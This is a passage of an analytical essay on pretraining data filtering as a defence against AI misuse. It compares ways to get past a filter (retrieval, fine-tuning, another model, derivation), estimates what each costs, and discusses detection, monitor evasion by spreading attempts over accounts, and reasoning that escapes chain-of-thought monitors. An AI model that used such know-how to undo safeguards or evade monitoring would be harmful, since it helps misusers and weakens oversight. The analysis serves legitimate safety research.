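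Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after the cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 chances at each problem. The pre-1931 models did far worse than models with the same design trained on the modern web, although their results improved slowly with scale. They report that every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the examples included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the function that decodes it by changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

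This is weak evidence about filtering because a date cutoff removes much more than a filter would. The 1930 model lacks the general knowledge about computers that a developer would normally keep, and its training text is also of lower quality. Scanning software made so many mistakes in the old books that, for the same compute, training on its transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human-typed versions. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The modern twin, which has the same design and training compute, outperformed the 1930 model on general tests. Dropping questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap, and the rest is probably due to the lower quality of the older text.

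Smaller projects have chosen cutoff dates with particular discoveries in mind. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, documents a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity. A related model, GPT-1900, has a cutoff five years earlier. The GPT-1905 training data includes Lorentz's electron theory, which contains some of the ideas needed for relativity. The documentation reports no attempt to have the model derive the rest. Such an attempt would be difficult because the derivation would have to fit within the 2,048 tokens the model can handle at a time, or perhaps three pages of text.

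Later knowledge can leak into training data even with a simple date rule, because a modern document may carry the wrong date or an old book may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to catch such documents, but an earlier version of their model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Modern tools can introduce later knowledge too. Newer scanning software sometimes inserted modern facts into old text, so Levine and colleagues are building their own. They also used current Claude models to grade and polish the 1930 model's conversation, and acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour.

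*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a more systematic way to look for leaks, using 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers measure how improbable each event's description is under a model, and separately test whether the model can recall the event. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. The descriptions do become more improbable around the models' cutoff dates, as they should. However, the test can't rule out that a correct answer about an earlier event came from a leaked modern account.

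Even a small leak matters when measuring derivation, because a single stray passage can let a model answer from memory a question that seems to require reasoning. Testing is also harder after filtering by topic than by date, because the developer has no list of later events that the model shouldn't know and has to write the test questions by hand.

### When reasoning can't supply the fact

Unlike an algorithm, many missing facts don't follow from anything else the model knows. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) draws on Kalai and Vempala's 2024 distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which someone has to observe. For example, a model can work out which of two decimal numbers is larger without having seen either, but it can't work out the year a novel was published.

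Longer reasoning should therefore help with systematic facts and do little for arbitrary ones. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested this on two sets of factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Letting reasoning models think for longer didn't consistently make them more accurate, and in many cases they gave more wrong answers. When wrong answers became rarer, it was often because the model declined more questions. The models lacked facts because they had failed to learn them or couldn't retrieve them, not because a filter had removed them, but reasoning its way to a missing fact is equally hard for a model in either case.

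Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries fall between the two categories, because the data make some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling which are true. In their theory, the model's chance of producing a discovery depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, which they call the monofact rate. This approach comes from a much older method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If 4 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees are each the only one of their species so far, the next bird has about a 4% chance of belonging to a species not yet seen.

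For a large training set and a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its data, the theory says that

chance of a discovery ≤ β × monofact rate,

where β is the highest probability that any plausible candidate is true. With an invented monofact rate of 4% and a β of 25%, at most 1% of the model's statements would be discoveries, which means at least 100 statements for each one. These are discoveries of any kind, so a user who wanted a particular one would have to wait much longer. The theory also implies that discoveries come with errors. If a quarter of the model's plausible guesses are true, it will produce three false ones for every discovery, and someone has to tell them apart.

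Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models from two open-weight families on materials science and gene regulation data with different monofact rates. They scored the models on exact matches with results from after the models' cutoff dates. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries, and this held across different reasoning budgets.

If the same is true of pretraining, filtering out rare facts around a topic might make a model worse at guessing, even when it has plenty of compute for reasoning. Part of the effect also carried over between scientific fields when the training data included some material from the target field, so a filter that misses a little material on a topic may leave the model better at guessing than that small amount suggests. Nobody has tested either inference on a filtered model.

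### What money has bought in mathematics

Open mathematical problems are an extreme case of missing knowledge because their solutions aren't in anyone's training data. Checking a solution also costs little, so the success rate translates fairly directly into the price of finding one.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, each system could spend up to $300 on each of 68 problems, so a full run cost at most $20,400 per system and $102,000 for all five. The best system solved two problems (3%), so it spent at most $10,200 per solved problem, including the cost of the 66 failures. Actual spending was lower if a system stopped early on any problem.

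The $10,200 is the cost of solving some problem from the list. Someone who needed the solution to one particular problem would most likely have spent $300 without getting it.

Rediscovering filtered knowledge should usually be easier than solving an open problem, because people have already found the filtered knowledge once, while everyone who has tried to solve an open problem has failed. A user also knows that the answer exists, which can make it worth continuing after many failures. However, most hazardous knowledge concerns the physical world, where a proposed answer is much harder to check than a proof.

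### A human precedent

In the 1960s, the Nth Country Experiment at the American laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore tested a similar question with people. Three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience tried to design a nuclear weapon using only the open literature. They spent about three person-years on it over roughly two and a half years, and the laboratory's specialists judged their design credible. The physicists had the training to choose a direction and recognise a wrong answer, whereas the small models needed hints to do this, which a novice user couldn't give them.

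## When is there a cheaper way than derivation?

The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had to derive their design because the existing ones were secret. Someone who wants knowledge that a filter removed from a model's training data may have easier options, because the removed documents are still wherever the developer found them and other models may have trained on them.

### Four routes

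There are four main ways to get filtered knowledge from an AI model:

- derivation by the filtered model
- retrieval, in which the user gives the filtered model the missing text, by pasting it into the prompt or through a search tool
- fine-tuning of the filtered model on the missing data
- another model, whose developer didn't filter its training data

A protection is only as strong as the easiest way around it. If the four routes would take a particular person D, R, F and M units of effort, that person needs only min(D, R, F, M). Likewise, in an attack tree where several branches lead to the same goal, the attacker takes the one that requires the least effort.

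Suppose a filtered model can derive a missing item for $2,000. Obtaining and running a comparable unfiltered model would cost $300, and fine-tuning the filtered one would cost $80. Retrieval is impossible because the exact document isn't available. The developer then builds a better filter that makes derivation a hundred times more expensive.

| Route | Old filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | $2,000 | $200,000 |
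| Another model | $300 | $300 |
| Fine-tuning | $80 | $80 |
| Price the attacker pays | $80 | $80 |

The better filter doesn't raise the price of getting the knowledge, because the cost of derivation matters only when every other route costs more. If the developer found a way to block fine-tuning, the price would rise to $300, far below the $200,000 cost of derivation.

Cheap fine-tuning can undo the filter's effect even when tests are expensive. In the earlier example of a medicine with a $5,000 laboratory test, filtering raised the expected cost from about $5,556 to $502,000. If $80 of fine-tuning gave the filtered model the unfiltered model's accuracy, the cost would fall to about $5,636, because a model that is usually right needs only about one test.

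How easily someone can give a model the missing knowledge depends on their access and skills. Anyone can paste a document into a prompt, but few people can fine-tune a model. Users of a hosted model can't alter its parameters unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The developer can also see any text they supply.

### Retrieval

O'Brien and colleagues tested retrieval on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the papers their keyword list came from and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone with the abstract would find trivial. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. With it, the filtered models did well, like the unfiltered one.

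Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. How much that matters depends on where the information is.

If the knowledge is public and easy to find, retrieving it takes a few minutes of searching and costs a fraction of a cent in compute, and no filter can make it harder to get than that. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably adds little in this case, since the user could have run the same search without it. That is true of a fact the user can copy from a page, but less obviously true of a long technical paper, which a novice might need a model to explain.

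The test doesn't answer this question, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It measured whether the models could read, but using a difficult paper also takes background knowledge, which a filter may have removed. A little evidence suggests that this background matters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When a question contained medical terms, the models repeated them but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models were small and had no source text, so a large filtered model with the right paper might do much better.

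If the information isn't public, the user needs a copy before retrieval can start. Someone who already has the secret document needs the model only to help interpret it, and everyone else has to look for another route. Many cases fall in between, with the information scattered across dozens of obscure documents. Retrieval then takes as much effort as finding the pieces does, and a model that can search the web by itself reduces that effort.

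Finding partial information about a missing method can also make it easier to derive, as the high-level hints did for some of the unlearned algorithms. A user who finds a vague description of the method may therefore need far less compute than one who finds nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which can make retrieval harder. It is further training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other because they make different routes harder, but someone can combine the routes, and none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by a test with the abstracts supplied.

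O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive documents in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

### Another model

A filter also does little if a comparable unfiltered model is available. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models lagged six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. Filtering a model that is well ahead of its unfiltered rivals therefore gives protection until one of them catches up. The protection lasts longer if rivals filter too.

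The other model may come from the same developer. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method for getting the equivalent of many differently filtered models from a single training run. A company could then give the public a restricted version and vetted users the full one. This would make filtering less of a burden on legitimate users, but it would also let anyone who could pass the vetting or steal the full version get the hazardous knowledge without deriving it.

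### Fine-tuning a language model

The best evidence on how much effort an alternative to derivation takes comes from fine-tuning, because researchers have to try to undo a filter to find out whether it is tamper-resistant.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. That was two passes through the whole collection of papers, or 305 million tokens in total. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after pretraining.

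Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text taught the filtered models no hazardous knowledge, whereas it quickly disabled circuit breaking when that was the only safeguard. An attacker can therefore undo some safeguards with almost any text, but undoing the filter seems to require relevant data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 AI processors. They estimate that one of the more demanding runs would take close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour, for someone who already had a suitable dataset.

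They treat a run of this length as enough to reverse the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues describe it as the amount of fine-tuning their models resisted. It is therefore unclear how much more a full recovery would take, though even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They wrote that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They expected data to be the main obstacle. The researchers who built the collection of papers and its accompanying tests reported spending over $200,000, so O'Brien and colleagues thought good fine-tuning data might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

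### Filtering words, and training against them

Rathi and Radford tried to make the filter stronger. They calculated their 7,000-fold slowdown by comparing each filtered model with a series of unfiltered ones. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest model trained with individual tokens removed. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 as much compute as the filtered model.

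A model can be very far behind in this sense and still catch up quickly with the right data. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the document filter took about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, and undoing the most effective token filter took 13 times as many. Both filters were harder to undo than RMU, but by much less than 7,000-fold.

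Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give absolute numbers for a similar test. They discarded the 20% of the training text that a classifier rated most medical. During pretraining, they also periodically updated the parameters to make the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents, which they call suppression. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart.

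| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the filter about 20 times harder to undo. General performance fell only slightly, although the models got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

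But even 20 times as much data is still a small amount. A novel has roughly 100,000 tokens, so an attacker would need about one novel's worth of medical papers to undo the document filter and about 20 novels' worth to undo the suppression as well. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, the compute for the longer run would cost less than ten cents. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms and that they were enough to undo every method they tried.

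O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their experiment, about 3,000 times what Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo a document filter. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the filters. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer specialist questions, which takes facts. Glarou and Jaggi's results are consistent with this. They kept fine-tuning their two largest models well after these predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered models did. Afterward, the models with suppression were still worse at medical questions than the models with only a document filter. An attacker who wants correct answers may therefore need much more data than the table suggests.

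### Models of proteins and genomes

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. Fine-tuning is a particular concern for these models because they are smaller than the leading language models and developers usually release them openly. Developers of several have left data on viruses out of training as a precaution.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 50 million protein sequences. At each size they trained one unfiltered model and several with viral data removed, from 0.11% of the sequences with the narrowest filter to 4.8% with the broadest. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their ability to predict other proteins. Measuring a cost multiplier requires an unfiltered model of the same size for comparison, and each filtered model had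 one.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed and recorded how long each took to match its twin. The largest model needed 12 to 20 hours on an H100, another AI processor, which would cost $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. At the same rate, the 650-million-parameter model would cost about $15, and the smallest two less than 15 cents.

The fine-tuned models got slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the gain and would hardly matter to an attacker who only wanted the missing ability.

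Fine-tuning on permitted data can also recover part of an ability lost to filtering, if the ability rests on general patterns. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. On a second set of tests, less closely related to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one remained behind.

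Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used their BioRiskEval tests on Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. They fine-tuned the model on all but one of a group of related species, then tested how well it predicted the one left out. Within 50 steps (0.72 hours on an H100), it predicted that species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training.

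Leaving out a whole genus, the next level up in biological classification, gave much weaker results. In one family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's error by about 20% but left it higher than on the harmless sequences. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker may therefore be able to use data on close relatives in place of the exact data that a filter removed, but data on more distant relatives may not help.

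Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations on a virus. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 H100-hours (about $116 at $4 an hour), the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, an unfiltered protein model. Without fine-tuning, a simple statistical model could extract some information about mutation effects from Evo 2's internal activity, which suggests that the filter hadn't removed all of it.

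Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they couldn't tell how much of the original weakness came from the filter. ESM-2 is a different kind of model, trained on proteins instead of genomes. But the comparison illustrates the fourth route, because anyone who wanted these predictions could have used ESM-2 in the first place.

### Does a larger model make the filter harder to undo?

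The studies agree that filtering lowers performance on the filtered subject more in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and Maiwald and colleagues in models of up to 3 billion, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion. As models grow, filtered ones improve on that subject much less than unfiltered ones. In the protein models, growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved a filtered model's predictions of viral mutations only about 36% as much as an unfiltered model's.

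The two studies disagree on whether undoing the filter also gets harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, and noted that this contradicted the earlier result.

Much of the conflict comes from the units. The number of fine-tuning tokens determines how much data an attacker has to find. Compute is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the size of the model, and it determines the bill for hardware. The share of pretraining compares the attacker's effort with the developer's. The three can move in different directions, as they do in Glarou and Jaggi's results:

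| From the smallest to the largest model | Tokens | Compute | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter (113 million to 1 billion parameters) | down by a quarter | up 7-fold | down 12-fold |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression (same sizes) | up 5-fold | up 49-fold | down by 40% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, broadest filter (150 million to 3 billion parameters) | up 2- to 5-fold | up more than 30-fold | up 2- to 5-fold |

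These are rough calculations from the published figures. Those for Glarou and Jaggi rely on the assumption that compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters.

The trend in fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens differs between studies because the researchers chose different amounts of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, and Rathi and Radford also trained larger models on more text. When pretraining grows with model size, the share falls unless the fine-tuning needed grows just as fast. It falls even for suppression, which needed five times as many fine-tuning tokens at the largest size. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens does.

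An attacker's costs depend on tokens and compute, not on the share of pretraining. Compute rises with model size in both studies that allow the comparison. The results differ on tokens, and so on how much data an attacker has to find. The number of tokens hardly changes with model size for Glarou and Jaggi's document filter but rises for the protein models.

Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens because they learn faster from each one. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. General English may prepare a model for medical papers better than non-viral proteins prepare it for viral ones, but nobody has tested this.

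The trend in the protein models is also less certain for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues tested it at only four points during fine-tuning, so they know only that it recovered between about 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens. The 650-million-parameter model needed about 1 billion. The larger model clearly took more compute, but it may not have needed more data. They trained each model only once.

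All these studies define recovery as catching up with an unfiltered model of the same size, which gets harder as models grow. But an attacker wants a model that is good enough for some purpose, whether or not it matches the unfiltered one. Since larger models learn faster and start out somewhat better, they may need less data to reach a fixed level of ability, even where they need more to match the unfiltered model.

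If the compute needed to undo the filter kept rising in proportion to model size, as it roughly did between the two largest protein models, undoing it in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But no one has published a test near that size, and Rathi and Radford suspect the trend could reverse, because very large models might learn dangerous abilities from the few documents that slip through a filter or from a few examples in a prompt.

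### What the dollar figures leave out

The $50 and $80 estimates cover only the compute for one successful run. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the data. They consider this reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For other subjects, the data could cost far more than the compute. If an attacker had to spend $20,000 assembling a dataset, the $50 run would be about 0.25% of the total.

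At that price, derivation can be cheaper. Fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense that restores a whole subject, whereas a user pays for derivation item by item. If each derivation costs $2,000, deriving is cheaper for someone who wants fewer than ten items, and buying the data is cheaper for someone who wants a hundred. But an attacker only has to assemble the dataset once, and anyone who receives a copy avoids the expense. Similarly, if the owner of the fine-tuned model posts it online, everybody else can use it as the cheap "other model".

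The estimates also assume that the attacker is skilled at fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues note that some attackers may not be able to fine-tune a language model, and even those who can will usually need several tries. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, tested different settings for each model and reported those that gave the fastest recovery, so the published token counts don't include the training done to find those settings.

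An attacker would also find it harder to know when to stop fine-tuning. The researchers could see when a model had recovered because they had an unfiltered twin and test questions with known answers. An attacker has no twin, and can write the test only if they already know the subject well. A fine-tuned model may sound more expert only because it has learned the vocabulary before the facts. The attacker must then tell correct answers from fluent wrong ones, just as with derivation.

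The estimates are too high in other ways, because Maiwald and colleagues deliberately overestimated the compute and tested only one kind of attack. They think other attacks may need less compute, such as supplying the missing information in the prompt. Their tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and they caution that nobody has worked out how these scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

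### Where derivation is the cheapest route left

If a missing fact is public and fits on a page, retrieving it will almost always be easier than deriving it, whether derivation would take ten attempts or ten million. If the missing ability comes from a large body of public data, as with protein sequences, a skilled attacker with an open-weight model will probably fine-tune the model on that data. In both cases, making derivation harder is a waste of effort until the data is harder to get, for example because access to sensitive datasets is restricted. Results from protein models are somewhat encouraging about such restrictions, because the models needed data from a viral family to predict that family well and didn't readily learn to do so from other families.

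The difficulty of deriving missing data matters most when the data are scarce or secret. Examples could include a company's unpublished measurements, or web pages that a developer's crawler collected before their owner took them down. In such cases, the attacker has nothing to paste into a prompt and too little to fine-tune on. The alternatives to derivation are to use a model that trained on the data, or to bribe or rob someone who has them.

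But a developer can filter only what is in the training data. If a document was always secret, an unfiltered model hasn't seen it either, so filtering isn't what keeps the knowledge out of reach. The same goes for results nobody has found yet. Every model has to derive them, and a filter can make that harder only by removing related knowledge that would have helped. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more rare facts make more discoveries, which suggests that removing such knowledge could have some effect.

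For an open-weight model, filtering can't raise the cost of deriving a result by more than it costs to undo the filter. Suppose an unfiltered model could derive a new result for $1,000 and a filtered one would need $8,000 because it lacks the background. If the background is public and fine-tuning restores it for $80, the attacker pays $1,080. If assembling the background data would cost $20,000, the attacker is better off paying $8,000 for the derivation. On a hosted model whose developer doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can't undo the filter, but they can still paste in whatever background fits in the prompt.

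## What is a barrier worth if some people can pay to pass it?

When deriving the missing knowledge is the cheapest way left to get it, a filter raises its price, but some people will still be able to pay. The filter's value depends on how many would-be attackers could afford the old price but not the new one, and on the risks that those who can still pay take by going ahead.

### Budgets

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a piece of knowledge and can each spend at least $1,000 to get it, and a filter raises the price from $1,000 to $100,000. If the number of people who can afford the knowledge is inversely proportional to its price, 10 can still pay. If the number is inversely proportional to the square root of the price, 100 can. In general, raising the price by a factor of k leaves 1,000 / kᵃ people, where a is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Nobody has measured a for people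 who want to cause mass harm, and in this example ten times as many people get past the filter if a is ½ as if it is 1.

Raising the price also stops no one unless some people could afford the old price but can't afford the new one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. In the earlier invented examples, a novice with $26,000 could afford to derive the algorithm with or without a filter, but could not afford the $502,000 needed to derive the medicine's best storage temperature with a filtered model.

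The novice might still get lucky, because $502,000 is the average cost of finding the temperature. The novice's $26,000 pays for five attempts at $5,020 each, which at a 1% success rate give a 4.9% chance of finding it. With the unfiltered model, five attempts would almost certainly succeed. If every such novice spent the full $26,000, the filter would stop about 19 out of 20 of them.

Knowledge is also easy to copy once someone has derived it. If one person who can still derive it posts the answer online, everyone else can get it without doing the derivation. Suppose that each person who derives it has a 5% chance of sharing it. With 10 such people, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. With 100, the chance is over 99%. So the number of people who can still derive the knowledge matters even if the only concern is the people the filter stops. The 5% is invented, and attackers may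 have good reasons to keep quiet.

Some people who have the resources to get past a barrier will decide not to try. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, distinguish deterring attackers, by making a target look too difficult, from defeating them once they try. According to the slides, deterrence is hard to measure and doesn't work on everyone. A filter can also deter only people who know how hard it is to get past. A novice who doesn't know that 99% of derivations fail may start anyway.

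### The people who can still pay

The 10 people who remain are not a random sample of the 1,000. People with money also tend to have organisation, skill and patience, so those 10 are probably the most dangerous, and the risk falls by a smaller proportion than the number of people does.

As an invented example, suppose each of the 990 people who drop out had a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm with the model's help, and each of the 10 who remain has a 10% chance. Before filtering, the expected number of harmful successes was 0.99 from the larger group and 1 from the smaller, so the filter removes 99% of the people but only about half the risk.

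But the model didn't cause all of that risk. Capable people need its help least, and some of them would succeed without it. If each of the 990 had a 0.01% chance of success without any AI model and each of the 10 had a 9% chance, the model would add 0.89 expected successes in the larger group and 0.1 in the smaller. The filter then prevents about 90% of the harm the model would add, which is the part a developer can affect.

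That answer holds only to the extent that capable people gain little from the model. It fails for a well-funded group missing one specialist, because the model could supply the missing expertise. It is also weaker if capable attackers do more damage when they succeed. If each of their successes did ten times the damage, this smaller group would account for more than half of the harm the model adds, and the filter would prevent only 47% of that harm.

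A novice who can pay for many attempts may still not recognise the right answer, while an expert with little money may need only a few attempts but probably needed the model less to begin with. Filtering is therefore a somewhat better barrier than the price alone suggests, at least where nobody can check an answer automatically.

### Getting noticed

Besides costing money, every attempt on a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, where someone might notice it. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being noticed, a user who makes 5 attempts has a 90% chance of going unnoticed (0.98⁵), and a user who makes 50 has a 36% chance.

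The user has to succeed before the developer notices. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the developer notices it with probability d, the user's chance of succeeding first is roughly p / (p + d) when both are small. If d is 2%, an unfiltered model that is right 90% of the time gives the user a 98% chance of getting the answer unnoticed. That chance falls to 33% at a success rate of 1%, and to about 5% at 0.1%. A larger budget doesn't improve these odds, so detection can stop people who can afford to keep trying.

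This calculation treats each attempt as having an independent chance of being detected. But a monitor that misses one phrasing of a request will probably miss the next fifty like it, just as a model that lacks an idea will lack it on every attempt. A user can also spread attempts over several accounts, so that the developer sees a few odd questions from each of ten accounts instead of fifty from one.

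Noticing an attempt is also of little use unless someone acts on it. In physical security, much of the theory of this comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs protection for nuclear material. Matter's course text *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines a system's effectiveness as the chance that guards reach the intruder in time, multiplied by the chance that they then stop the intruder. An alarm counts towards the first chance only if guards can arrive before the intruder finishes. Matter calls the last alarm on the intruder's path that meets this condition the critical detection point.

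A fence that takes an hour to cut through gives guards no extra time to respond if the first alarm is behind it, because they don't set out until the alarm goes off. Training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025) list "delay after detection" as a principle. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) shows that a site can fail because the alarm comes too late, the barriers after it are too weak, or the guards are too slow.

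The same arithmetic applies to a filter. Suppose a derivation takes 50 attempts at one a day, each attempt has a 2% chance of triggering an alert, and the developer needs 10 days to review an alert and close the account. Only alerts in the first 40 days come early enough to stop the derivation, and the chance of at least one is 55%. If the review takes 30 days, the chance falls to 33%. If the user makes all 50 attempts in one afternoon, the chance is zero. The developer has the most time to respond when each attempt requires a slow laboratory test.

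In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer responds by suspending accounts that keep making suspicious requests, then banning them. A person reviews serious incidents and reports some to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name. A ban can't take back an answer the user already has, but a report to the police can still help if using the answer would take months.

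Alarms also go off for innocent reasons. Wind can trip a motion sensor, and a medical student's questions could trip a monitor for dangerous biology. In Sandia's *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (2021), Aragon, Baum and colleagues recommend counting a new system's nuisance alarms, typically for 30 days, before certifying it. If a hosted model has a million harmless conversations a day on related subjects and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, staff have a thousand false alarms to review every day. That workload limits how sensitive a developer can make the monitor, and so how high d can be.

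Nobody monitors an open-weight model that a user runs at home, so d is zero and extra reasoning delays the user without any risk of detection. All of the filter's value then comes from the people who can't afford the derivation or give up on it. Developers also need filtering most for open-weight models, because users can so easily remove other safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research organisation, said in an October 2026 interview that her team had found removing them "pretty trivial and low-cost".

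### Reasoning in the open

Filtering might make misuse easier to notice. One participant in an online discussion considered hazardous knowledge that a model could piece together from many individually harmless documents. If a developer removed the documents that state it outright, the model might have to work it out in text that a monitor could read. In the earlier example of the quadratic formula, the monitor would see the model completing the square.

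Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, in which information about each token passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written reasoning at some point. Models often write out their steps on easier tasks too, but they don't have to, so this is less dependable.

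Models can fail to complete even short chains of reasoning without writing out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines questions that join two facts, such as asking for the capital of the country where a composer was born. Models often know both facts but fail to combine them. They fail when the second step falls outside the range of the training data, and filtering would tend to put it there.

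Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning can be incomplete. A model could do the incriminating part without writing it down, and they think future training may make the text less readable. Much of this worry concerns models that hide their own aims. It matters less here, because the bad intentions are the user's and the model has no obvious reason to hide its steps. But for the same reason, the text may contain no sign of bad intent. Each step of a derivation may look like ordinary science, so a monitor has to recognise where the steps are leading. To do that it probably needs some of the knowledge that the filter removed, so the developer would have to keep a separate unfiltered monitor.

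Doubts about written reasoning grew in 2026. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (2026) reports that OpenAI built part of its GPT-6 Astra model as a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything, so part of the reasoning never becomes text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Those companies have a reason to do so, since studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

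*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes looped designs to help models combine facts. This is a problem for filtering, because a model that combined facts well without writing out its reasoning would be better at deriving the filtered knowledge and would leave less reasoning for a monitor to read. The developer could still check the answers, including those from failed attempts, because the model has to write them out for the user.

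### Knowledge and laboratory work

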